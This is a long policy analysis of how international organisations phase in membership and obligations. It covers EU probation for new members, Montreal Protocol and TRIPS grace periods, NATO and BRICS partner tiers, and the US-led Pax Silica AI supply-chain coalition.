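Since 2020 the Commission has grouped the negotiating chapters into clusters. Talks on the courts, corruption and fundamental rights open first and close last, and members can reopen a finished chapter if the candidate reverses its reforms. This keeps a government from winning early approval and then easing off, but like every other condition on candidates, it stops working at entry.

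Members can also grant the benefits of membership in stages. The Union has offered to let Western Balkan countries join its euro payments system, and Ukraine and Moldova have linked their electricity grids to the Union's. In October 2026, the Commission proposed extending such access in energy, transport, digital policy and defence. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission adopts documents on EU preparation for future enlargement*, access would depend on a candidate's progress, and the Union could revoke it.

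Voters may accept a painful reform for a benefit that arrives next year when they would not accept it for membership a decade away. But a candidate that already has much of what it wants has less reason to finish its reforms. Il Foglio's *The EU has lost its enthusiasm for enlargement* (2026) reports the opposite worry, that candidates will be stuck for years in a new intermediate stage before full membership. The Commission had also considered "reverse enlargement", which would have let some candidates join immediately with limited rights that the Union could take back, but it dropped the idea after some large members objected.

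The Union's leverage is also weak between the signing of the treaty and entry, because members have already made the political decision to admit the candidate. According to CeSPI, an Italian research institute, the Union monitored Croatia's courts and handling of war crimes during this period, before Croatia joined in 2013. The Commission wants to do the same for future entrants and to be able to postpone entry as a last resort. Members disagree on whether postponement should need unanimity.

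### Probation after entry

The larger proposed change would apply after entry. In a 2025 enlargement communication published by the Council of the EU, the Commission wrote that future accession treaties would need stronger safeguards against backsliding. European Western Balkans' *Safeguards against backsliding* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Marta Kos, the commissioner for enlargement, called the need for these safeguards a lesson of the 2004 enlargement and said there should be "no Trojan horses". Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg then proposed limiting new members' rights for a transitional period, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Nemačka, Francuska i države Beneluksa predlažu ograničeno pravo glasa za nove članice*.

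On 6 October the Commission proposed a 15-year probation for new members, during which the other members could suspend a newcomer's voting rights if it seriously violated the Union's values. New members also could not veto some decisions on later candidates, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Internal Reforms For EU Enlargement* (2026). Montenegro, for example, could not join and then hold up Albania to extract a concession. This would address the problem that India and Pakistan pose for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where whichever entered first could block the other.

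Members can write these terms into an accession treaty without changing Article 7. Changing the article would require the consent of every existing member, including any that feared becoming its target. A candidate has a strong reason to accept the terms because it wants to join, so the best time to secure leverage over a future member is before it enters.

Ireland, which chaired the talks among the members, suggested ten years with a possible extension of five. Most governments supported this, though some still wanted 15 years, according to Calea Europeană's *Președinția irlandeză a Consiliului UE propune reducerea la zece ani a perioadei*. For the states that joined in May 2004, a ten-year probation would have ended in May 2014, covering Orbán's new constitution but nothing Law and Justice did in Poland. A 15-year probation would have lasted until May 2019 and covered both.

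The members also disagree about how to trigger the safeguard. The table assumes that Montenegro has become the 28th member, that it has no vote on its own case, and that the Union's usual voting thresholds apply.

| Rule | What it takes to act | What it takes to stop action |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, which some members want | All 27 other members | One member |
| Qualified majority, Ireland's compromise | 15 members with 65 percent of the population | 13 members, or a smaller group with more than 35 percent of the population |
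| Reversed qualified majority, the Commission's proposal | A proposal from the Commission | 15 members with 65 percent of the population |

Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg have about 40 percent of the Union's population, so under the reversed rule these five could uphold a sanction that all the other members opposed. The threat of sanctions would be much more credible than under Article 7, but the Commission and a few large states would gain a great deal of power.

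Ambassadors broadly backed Ireland's position in mid-November. The Commission then presented draft treaty text that kept the ten years and the possible extension but restored the reversed rule. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană vrea să monitorizeze Muntenegru încă 10 ani* reports that the draft adds monitoring after entry, which Germany, France and the Netherlands had requested. Other members doubt that monitoring would add much to the reports and court cases that already apply to every member. The experience of Bulgaria and Romania suggests that monitoring alone would do little, but in this case members could back it by suspending Montenegro's votes.

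The older safeguard clauses, which covered fields such as the internal market and judicial cooperation, lasted only three years. Members are moving toward extending these to ten years too. According to the Bulgarian news site Taralezh, members could add another five years if they had imposed corrective measures in the first nine.

### The candidates and their objections

Montenegro is the furthest along and would be the first state to join on these terms. The members aim to sign its treaty by June 2027, according to Sözcü's *Avrupa Birliği kuralları değiştirdi*, and Il Foglio reports that Montenegro could join as early as 2028 and Albania a year later. The Commission has also drawn up roadmaps for Albania, Moldova and Ukraine. These three countries are probably still several years from membership, according to The Straits Times' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding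 by new members*. The other Western Balkan countries have no roadmap. It was still unclear in November whether Montenegro's probation would set a precedent for them all.

Montenegro's government and some members warn that suspending voting rights could create second-class members, and they want any sanction to rest on objective criteria. Italy and Austria are among the governments that fear strict safeguards will make entry harder. Several governments particularly object to punishing a breach of "loyal cooperation", a duty so broad that members might use it against a newcomer that merely disagreed with them. According to Eunews, Kos has replied that a state that keeps the rules will not notice the safeguards. That is a fair answer if the breach of the rule of law is well defined, but less so if it is vague. It also doesn't explain why an older member should face a slower procedure for the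 same conduct.

Ukraine's main complaint is that the Commission wants to limit subsidies and market access for some Ukrainian farm products after the country joins. Taras Vysotskyi, who speaks for Ukraine on agriculture, accepts a transition period but has said that a permanent restriction would contradict the logic of full membership, according to Gândul's *Comisia Europeană propune noi reguli pentru statele care vor să adere*. Agriculture accounts for about a fifth of Ukraine's economy, so such a limit would noticeably reduce the reward for reform. Probation also reduces that reward, since a vote that others can suspend is worth less to a candidate than a secure one.

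Existing members may loosen the rules for themselves. Italy's government wants to abolish rule-of-law conditions on money in the Union's 2028–34 budget, according to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026). If Italy succeeded, the Union would lose the tool it used to get around the veto in Hungary's case, and only new members on probation would face a comparable threat.

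## Grace periods and phased obligations

The European Union makes a candidate carry out most of its reforms before it joins, but an agreement can also admit a state immediately and let some of its duties begin later. This helps a government that accepts the goal but does not yet have the money or officials to meet the rules. Existing members need not lower their own obligations to admit it, as Gilligan's theory of different duties for different members would suggest. But the state may still be unready or unwilling to comply when the extra time runs out.

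### Four designs

| Design | When the duty binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | In full, on a set date | Developing countries' deadlines in the World Trade Organization's intellectual-property agreement |
| Rising schedule | In steps, on set dates | Cuts in refrigerant gases under the Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment |
| Threshold delay | When the state crosses a measured level | An exemption that ends when the United Nations no longer classes a country as least developed |
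| Open-ended special treatment | No date or test brings it into force | Most developing-country rights in the World Trade Organization |

A fixed delay is simple, but a state can put off all preparation until the last day without anyone noticing. Under a rising schedule, the delay shows early because a state that is falling behind misses the first step. A threshold fits the duty to a country's circumstances, but it gives a state near the threshold a reason to under-report. An AI agreement might set a threshold for computing power. Open-ended treatment is easy to grant but hard to withdraw, because the states that benefit usually have to consent to ending it. Many agreements combine these designs.

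### Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Under the original terms, which appear in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 5*, a qualifying developing country could make each cut ten years later than the other parties to meet its "basic domestic needs". A country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of these substances per person a year, either when it joined or at any time in the treaty's first ten years. Its consumption could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay.

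For a country of 50 million people, the limit is 50 million times 0.3 kilograms, or 15,000 tonnes a year. A country of that size that consumes 10,000 tonnes when it joins qualifies for the delay and can raise its consumption by half. The baseline for its later cuts is its average consumption in 1995–97 or 15,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. If its average for CFCs is 12,000 tonnes, it may consume up to 12,000 tonnes a year from July 1999, 6,000 from 2005, 1,800 from 2007 and none from 2010. A country of the same size that consumes 16,000 tonnes gets no delay unless it brings its consumption below 15,000.

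Under the CFC timetables listed on the blog dramarnathgiri (2013), developed countries froze their consumption in July 1989 and ended it in 1996. They had earlier agreed to end it in 2000, with developing countries following ten years later. Developing countries kept their 2010 deadline when developed countries moved theirs up, so the final gap was fourteen years. Their baseline years also came eight to ten years after the treaty, so a developing country that consumed more in the meantime got a higher baseline.

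The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol promised subsidies and technology only in general terms. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries mainly finance. It pays the incremental costs of compliance, meaning the extra amount a factory spends because of the treaty. The parties also made developing countries' obligations depend partly on this support. Under the current UNEP text, a developing country that has taken every practicable step can notify the others that it cannot comply because their help was inadequate. The parties may not use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the case.

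The parties wrote separate schedules for later substances. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption of HCFCs in 2013 and cut it by 10 percent in 2015, 35 percent in 2020 and 67.5 percent in 2025. They must stop in 2030, but until 2040 they may use an average of 2.5 percent of their baseline a year, mostly to service old equipment.

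The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs, to the Montreal Protocol. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The general schedule began in 2019 (UK government, 2024). Developing countries fall into two groups that start later, and the second includes India and Saudi Arabia.

| Limit, as a share of the baseline | First group, from | Second group, from |
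|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2024 | 2028 |
| 90 percent | 2029 | 2032 |
| 80 percent | – | 2037 |
| 70 percent | 2035 | 2042 |
| 50 percent | 2040 | – |
| 20 percent | 2045 | – |
| 15 percent | – | 2047 |

The first group's baseline depends on its HFC consumption in 2020–22, and the second group's on its consumption in 2024–26. Each country also adds 65 percent of its HCFC baseline. A mistake in these figures affects every later limit. In November 2025 the parties accepted revised data from Nigeria that roughly doubled its reported average HFC consumption for 2020–22, according to UNEP. Brazil's revision lowered its figure for 2022 by more than a tenth.

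### Membership, results and enforcement

The treaty has grown from 29 states and the European Community to 198 parties, which amounts to universal ratification (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). The world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026).

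Developing countries have phased out CFCs, halons and three other substances, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Vietnam, for example, joined in 1994 and has since ended its consumption of CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride, VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports. Developing countries are also ahead of their required HCFC cuts, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

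From 1991 to 2025, donors pledged $5.1 billion to the Fund and it paid out $3.9 billion. It has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, including national offices to run the controls and training for customs officers. Under funding rules that UNEP reproduces, companies that switched to HFCs to comply with the earlier cuts can still get money for a second conversion.

Parties report their consumption every year, and 194 of the 198 had sent their 2024 figures by the end of October 2025. If a country appears to have breached its obligations, a committee examines the case. The parties can then offer the country help, issue a formal caution or suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including trade rights.

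The parties move slowly through these steps. North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to stop producing the gases by 2023, but it reported producing almost 25 tonnes that year, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. In November 2025 the parties suspended all HCFC trade with the country, the first time they had used this measure. North Korea's consumption in 2024 was only 1.4 percent above its promised level, but it had also not answered repeated requests for an explanation, which may have counted against it as much as the excess.

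The first HFC freeze for developing countries took effect in 2024, and several countries broke it. Mali reported consuming more than four times its permitted amount and intends to ask for a revised baseline. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines submitted a plan that delayed compliance until 2035. The parties asked it for a new plan and warned that they might cut off its HFC supply. Both countries will keep receiving aid as long as they cooperate.

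### How far each part explains the result

The delay alone did not persuade the largest developing countries to join. The treaty had offered it since 1987, but China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Fund. This suggests that the money mattered, although the treaty's limits on trade with outsiders were taking effect at about the same time.

Those limits also made the delay more valuable. Under the 1987 text printed in East Germany's official gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), members could import controlled substances from a non-party only if the parties found that it fully complied with Article 2, which contains the timetable for developed countries. A developing country that wanted to sell these substances to members therefore got the ten extra years only if it joined, which made the grace period itself a benefit of membership.

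Cheap substitutes also helped, and for some uses they existed before the treaty. Consumers were already boycotting spray cans that contained CFCs in the 1970s, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an institute that campaigns for such controls. The delay let developing countries convert with technology that richer countries had already paid to develop. But even with a cheap substitute available, the owner of a working factory has little reason to replace equipment early, and the Fund could cover the cost of doing so.

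After 1990, every developing country outside the treaty faced the trade limits and could get the delay and the money by joining, so nobody can separate these effects with much confidence. The Kigali Amendment offers a partial test, because its ban on HFC trade with non-parties starts only in 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Most governments evidently did not need an immediate trade threat to ratify. But they already belonged to the treaty and knew how the Fund worked, so they were easier to recruit than outsiders were in 1990.

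Funding is getting tighter. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, only $360 million of it new. Their expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations. At the July talks, donors had complained that the estimates were too high, partly because much of an earlier budget had gone unspent. If the donors are wrong, some developing countries will be able to argue under Article 5 that they missed their cuts for lack of help.

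### Transition periods and special treatment in the WTO

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in January 1995. It requires members to protect patents, copyrights and similar rights, but gave poorer members more time to comply. The original deadlines for developing countries have expired, as *Implementing the Doha Declaration in OAPI Legislation* (2024) notes. The least developed countries, which the United Nations defines by income, health and education, and economic vulnerability, are still exempt from most of the agreement.

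The least-developed countries' exemption from TRIPS was supposed to last about a decade. Members have extended it three times, to 2013, 2021 and now July 2034 (Kanth, 2021, *LDCs obtain 13 year TRIPS transition period, but nothing on post-graduation*). If it runs its full course, the exemption will have lasted 39 years.

Under the latest extension, the WTO Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021), a country loses the exemption in 2034 or when it leaves the least developed category, whichever comes first. A country whose economy improves can therefore have to comply with almost the whole agreement at once, which gives it a reason to postpone leaving the category. The least developed members had asked to keep the exemption for another twelve years after leaving. Kanth, citing unnamed sources, reports that the United States, the European Union and others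 pressed them to drop the request. The decision also preserves the right to seek more extensions.

In most other areas of WTO law, members declare for themselves whether they are developing countries, and no level of income ends that status. About 150 provisions grant these countries special rights or assistance, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. Some of the provisions give them more time to carry out commitments.

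China kept this status as it became the world's second-largest economy, though it had accepted some extra duties when it joined the WTO in 2001. In September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. According to Fortune (2025), the issue had obstructed agreement with the United States on WTO reform. The announcement does not affect China's existing rights. The decision was China's own and sets no rule for ending other members' special treatment.

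The Montreal Protocol has a similar difficulty because it still classifies China as a developing country. The United States has proposed reclassifying it, which would speed up China's cuts and end its eligibility for the Fund.

### Why some delays end on time

TRIPS gave both developing and least developed countries extra time to comply, but only the least developed had a written right to ask for extensions. Their deadline was repeatedly extended, while the one for developing countries expired. The least developed countries also had the least capacity to comply. Hold and Mercurio (2013) observe in *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* that these countries had made little progress by 2013 because of economic, financial and administrative constraints. In 2005 members had set up a process for them to identify the help they needed, but Hold and Mercurio find major shortcomings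 in it and call for better coordination.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries more help in preparing than TRIPS did, and its intermediate limits showed which ones were struggling years before the final date. A country that could not freeze its CFC consumption in 1999 still had more than a decade to end it. The TRIPS exemption ended without comparable intermediate steps.

Compliance with the ozone treaty also became easier with time. As richer countries stopped using CFCs, companies developed better substitutes and had fewer customers for the old equipment. Delay does less to make patent protection affordable for a poor country, which may have to pay more for medicines and technology whenever the protection starts. Other states also have less reason to insist on a deadline for patent protection, because the poorest countries make up little of the market that patent holders care about, whereas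 CFCs from any country damage the ozone layer that protects everyone.

Narrow exceptions can make a deadline easier to keep. Some developing countries will still need HCFCs to repair air conditioners after 2030, and the small servicing allowance lets them use HCFCs for this without postponing the phase-out. Governments discussed the allowance in July 2025 and left it at 2.5 percent.

### Leakage and unequal means

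A delay may simply move the regulated activity to the states it exempts. The Montreal Protocol's per-person limit for developing countries would have allowed a large shift of this kind. If four billion people in those countries had each used the permitted 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, they would have consumed 1.2 million tonnes annually, roughly as much as the whole world used in the mid-1980s.

The treaty therefore also limited the delay to basic domestic needs, so a country could not use it to justify building an export industry. The parties let producers elsewhere exceed their own limits to supply developing countries, which then had less need for new factories. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set this allowance at up to 15 percent of a producer country's 1991 output for the pesticide methyl bromide. The end date probably discouraged companies from moving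 in a way that an open-ended exemption would not, since a new plant would have to close or convert within a few years.

Some leakage happened anyway. A 2020 study found that companies were dumping inefficient air conditioners with obsolete refrigerants in ten African markets, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. The Environmental Investigation Agency is also concerned that developing countries have reported producing more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014, with the difference reaching almost 20,000 weighted tonnes by 2024. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so the difference may be exports to developed countries or unrecorded trade.

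Another objection is that a single date for all states ignores which of them caused the problem and which can afford to fix it. Article 5 addresses part of this by measuring consumption per person and by having richer countries pay. But it still puts China and small island states in the same category. A small country must license imports and train technicians even if it consumes very little. Cuba argued at the July 2026 talks that these fixed costs make compliance relatively more expensive for such countries.

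More groups with separate schedules would fit countries' circumstances better, but they would also invite more claims for special terms. Azerbaijan, for which the Kigali Amendment took effect only in 2026, has asked the parties to consider how its HFC limits should apply. Canada replied that countries outside Article 5 had received different schedules based on how they identified themselves, not on objective criteria. Because there is no published measure for assigning schedules, the parties will have to settle requests like Azerbaijan's by negotiation.

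## Observers and partners

A grace period makes a state a member before it carries the full duties, whereas an observer or partner takes part in some of an organisation's work, and may even pay for it, without being a member. Members use observer and partner statuses to keep a candidate involved while they decide whether to admit it, and to work with states that they will never admit or that do not want to join.

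### What partners get, and what they can influence

Observers and partners usually have few formal rights. Observers at the African Union can attend public sessions and receive documents that are not confidential. They may speak at other meetings if invited, but they cannot vote. NATO's partners can train with its forces and join its operations, but they have no vote, and the allies do not promise to defend them. NATO uses the word "partner" for candidates, troop contributors, donors and recipients of aid, so we can infer little from the name about whether a state is moving toward membership.

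Partners can still shape an organisation. *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states* (Hofmann, Andreska and colleagues, 2023) examines the 198 relationships that the African Union, NATO and the Organization of American States (OAS) had with outside states. It classifies the outside state as making a sustained contribution of money, staff or expertise in 78 of them, including 23 of NATO's 40.

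A state's influence depends on how it contributes. Australia gave $680 million to a NATO fund for the Afghan army, more than a fifth of the total. It sat on the steering committee and could check how NATO spent the money, but could not set the priorities. Switzerland got more say in a NATO programme against corruption in defence ministries, because it helped lead the programme's fund and supplied experts who worked on its training material. At the Organization of American States, Swedish money helped turn a pilot project in Guatemala into a specialised programme that trained civil-society groups. Some members were uncomfortable with this, since the organisation had mostly worked with governments.

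Hofmann and colleagues chose the largest contributors as their examples and do not try to work out what the organisations would have done without those contributors. The examples are good evidence that outsiders can steer particular programmes, but weaker evidence about decisions that members take by vote, such as whom to admit. They also help explain why some states are content to remain partners. India has said it does not want to join the OECD, but has contributed from outside to its standards on taxation and corporate governance.

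### From partner to member of NATO

NATO created the Partnership for Peace in January 1994 for former communist states and for neutral ones such as Sweden. Each partner chooses its own mix of exercises, training and reforms. In the partnership's founding document, NATO promises to consult with any partner that sees a direct threat to its security, but does not promise military help.

Of the 34 states that have joined the partnership, 16 have become NATO members, including every state the alliance has admitted since 1999. The other 18 include Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, which have never applied, and Russia, so the ratio is weak evidence about the chances of a state that wants to join NATO.

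In April 1999 NATO added the Membership Action Plan for states that wanted to join. Each candidate submits a yearly programme of reforms covering its politics, laws, armed forces, budget and protection of secrets, and the allies comment on its progress. The plan does not guarantee entry or set a date for it.

| State | Joined the partnership | Entered the action plan | Joined NATO | Time in the plan |
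|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 1994 | – | March 1999 | – |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 1994 | April 1999 | March 2004 | 4 years 11 months |
| Croatia | 2000 | May 2002 | April 2009 | 6 years 11 months |
| Montenegro | 2006 | December 2009 | June 2017 | 7 years 6 months |
| Albania | 1994 | April 1999 | April 2009 | 10 years |
| North Macedonia | 1995 | April 1999 | March 2020 | 20 years 11 months |
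| Finland | 1994 | – | April 2023 | – |
| Sweden | 1994 | – | March 2024 | – |

The allies have invited twelve states into the plan, and eleven have joined NATO. The twelfth is Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose leaders are divided over membership. The allies mostly offered the plan to states they were already inclined to admit, so the plan may explain only part of this high rate.

North Macedonia waited mainly because Greece objected to its former name, Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. Its reforms had little to do with the delay. At their Bucharest summit in April 2008, the allies invited Albania and Croatia and told Macedonia that it would get an invitation once it had settled the dispute. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken an earlier agreement by objecting, but Macedonia still had to agree, in 2018, to change its name before it could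 join. A single member can therefore keep a candidate out even after the candidate has carried out its yearly programmes for two decades.

Finland and Sweden applied in May 2022 and skipped the action plan. They were established democracies whose forces had trained with NATO's for 28 years. During the 2011 war in Libya, Swedish aircraft flew about 30 percent of the alliance's reconnaissance missions, according to a study that Hofmann and colleagues cite. Finland became a member within eleven months of applying, while Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden for almost a year longer. Partnership had already given both states much of the preparation that the plan provides, although neither had used it as a route to membership for most of those 28 years.

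### The promise to Georgia and Ukraine

Georgia and Ukraine also joined the partnership in 1994, and Hofmann and colleagues list both among the partners that gave NATO money, troops or equipment. In 2014 NATO gave Georgia the same enhanced partner status as Finland and Sweden, and in 2020 it gave Ukraine that status too, but neither Georgia nor Ukraine is a member.

At the Bucharest summit the United States wanted to offer both countries the action plan. Germany and France refused, partly because they feared Russia's reaction. As a compromise, the allies declared that the two countries "will become members of NATO", but gave them no date, no action plan and no protection in the meantime.

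Russia went to war with Georgia four months later and has kept troops in two breakaway regions since. It seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. In 2023 the allies dropped the requirement that Ukraine go through the action plan, and a year later they called its path to membership irreversible. But by then, admitting Ukraine could have drawn them into the war.

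Scholars disagree about how much the promise contributed to these wars. Some argue that it alarmed Russia without deterring it. Others reply that Ukraine had renounced membership of military alliances in 2010, that the 2014 crisis began over an agreement with the European Union, and that Russia did not attack when Finland joined NATO. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the promise gave a hostile neighbour a reason to act before any guarantee took effect. The neighbour could also keep the candidate out by occupying part of its territory, since the allies would be reluctant to take on the dispute.

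Finland and Sweden faced the same gap between applying and joining, but they had some protection. In May 2022, a week before they applied, Britain signed declarations with both countries promising to help if they were attacked. The wait was also fairly short, and much of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine.

Partner status seems to lead to membership when the members already want the state to join and it mainly has reforms left to finish. A state tends to be kept waiting when a member has an objection that no reform can meet, or when admitting it would commit the members to a conflict they want to avoid. Written steps toward membership help with unfinished reforms but do not remove a member's objection. They may also make the wait more dangerous if members use them to announce that they intend to admit the state years before anyone will protect it.

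### The BRICS partner category

BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, created a partner category at its summit in Kazan, Russia, in October 2024. Many governments wanted to join, but BRICS decides by consensus, so every new member can block decisions. Partners can attend a special session at summits and foreign ministers' meetings, and other meetings if the members agree. They have no part in the consensus, so BRICS could accept more states as partners without giving them a veto.

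Ten states became BRICS partners in 2025: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. None of them became a full member that year. Indonesia became a full member in January 2025, but BRICS leaders had approved its candidacy in 2023, before the partner category existed. One year is too short to tell whether partners will become members, since even the fastest candidates spent almost five years in NATO's action plan. BRICS has also not published the steps a partner would take to become a member.

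Waiting for full membership matters less here than at NATO, because full members get no defence guarantee or special market access that partners lack. But association can still put a state at risk. In July 2025 President Trump threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on any country that aligned itself with what he called the group's anti-American policies. A partner could face that tariff as easily as a member, despite having no vote on those policies.

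### How Pax Silica grew

Partner tiers already exist in AI. The main example is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It started at a meeting in Washington on 12 December 2025, which Singapore attended "at the invitation of the United States", according to its digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had picked its most trusted partners. Singapore was the only one from Southeast Asia, although Malaysia was also investing in chips and data centres.

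ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven states that signed Pax Silica's founding declaration: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some accounts, including one by VOA, leave out the United Kingdom. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Hofmann and colleagues expected organisations to avoid formal ties with outsiders in their first years, because such ties can disrupt how the organisations are run. Pax Silica had guests on its first day, perhaps because it had few rules that outsiders could disrupt.

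Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed on to Pax Silica in January 2026, and India followed. Early that year, Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* noted that the coalition still lacked the Netherlands, which is crucial to chipmaking. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that the Dutch signed in June, together with Germany, Greece and the European Union. The EU had been a guest six months earlier. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had objected to the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe.

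Counts of the membership in June 2026 differ, but most of the differences can be explained. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* names 21 members in the article and gives 24 in a photo caption. The list of 21 omits Chile and Panama, which were about to sign, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Adding them makes 23. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the initiative, announced nine new parties, but the State Department then listed ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The tenth brings the total to 24. Helberg's own total was 22. He may have left out the United States and the tenth newcomer.

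By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the research group ORF America counted 26, made up of 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan. The two totals agree if ITIF did not count Taiwan.

### Estonia and the statement on AI

Pax Silica also has an observer, Estonia, which joined on 25 June 2026, according to the Estonian foreign ministry (cited in Mussa 2026). The announcement, as Mussa reports it, did not explain what an observer may attend or receive, or how Estonia could become a full participant.

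On the same day, Estonia was among 35 countries named as signatories of a separate statement on AI. The founding declaration had 24 signatories at the time, so at least eleven of the 35 had not signed it, and the statement has a wider group of signatories than Pax Silica itself. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits its signatories to very little. They "support" policies that favour innovation, "plan" to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and "seek" to encourage private investment. The National reports that Helberg said governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. A state that signs accepts no limit on AI development, so its signature is poor evidence that it would accept one later.

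### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at a meeting called a "Founders Retreat", ten Pax Silica participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, apparently the first ten states to join. More than half of the coalition's participants did not sign that day, which created a smaller group within the coalition.

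In the declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full, the signatories agree that they need to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and data networks. They call protecting both a shared endeavour and resolve to set up working groups, but they do not commit themselves to any particular export control, inspection or payment. The five working groups were still only proposals at the retreat, where participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

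Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times interview with Helberg that Anews cites. Their signatures remained unconfirmed in early December. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a 25 November commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine participants. So did Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December but dated 17 November in its text. Both may describe only the original signing, so they do not rule out that the four signed later.

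China objects to the arrangement. Science and Technology Daily calls it an exclusive small circle, and China's foreign ministry told reporters that it opposes closed groupings in AI, VOA reports. China has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. But governments have not had to choose sides so far. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan, a BRICS partner, signed up to Pax Silica in June. Belonging to both is easy while neither group requires much of its members, but it can become difficult when a rival's exercises or technology are involved. Serbia had agreements with both NATO and a Russian-led alliance, and pressure from NATO members contributed to its 2020 decision to suspend military exercises with everyone, according to Hofmann and colleagues.

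### Entry terms and duties

Neither the San Francisco Declaration nor the AI statement contains entry criteria, and the United States does not appear to have published any elsewhere. In practice it invites the states it wants. Bean reports criticism that the membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada attended the launch as a guest but did not become a member. Without criteria, Canada cannot tell what it would have to change to join, nor can Estonia tell what separates an observer from a signatory.

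Pax Silica went from seven signatories to about 25 in eight months. The Budapest Convention took more than three years to reach eleven parties, but each of those had to change its criminal law where necessary and answer other parties' requests for evidence. Singapore's government describes the founding declaration of Pax Silica as non-binding. According to Agence Europe, the European Union joined on the understanding that the declaration was "not legally binding" and would not affect the EU's own decision-making. By the measure Downs and colleagues proposed, an agreement has almost no depth if a state can sign it and carry on as before. Pax Silica's rapid growth is therefore weak evidence of how fast an agreement with real limits could add members.

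Duties may still grow through separate deals between the United States and each partner. Bean considers this a strength because each country can contribute what it does best. These deals can also burden particular states. The Philippines, which signed the founding declaration but was not among the ten in San Francisco, is the site of a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of people protested against it in November, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

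The benefits are also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. A planned system for faster customs checks, starting in Panama, would favour partners that ship AI goods through the canal. Its second phase may extend to Indonesia, which had not joined when Bean wrote, so the advantage might not be limited to members.

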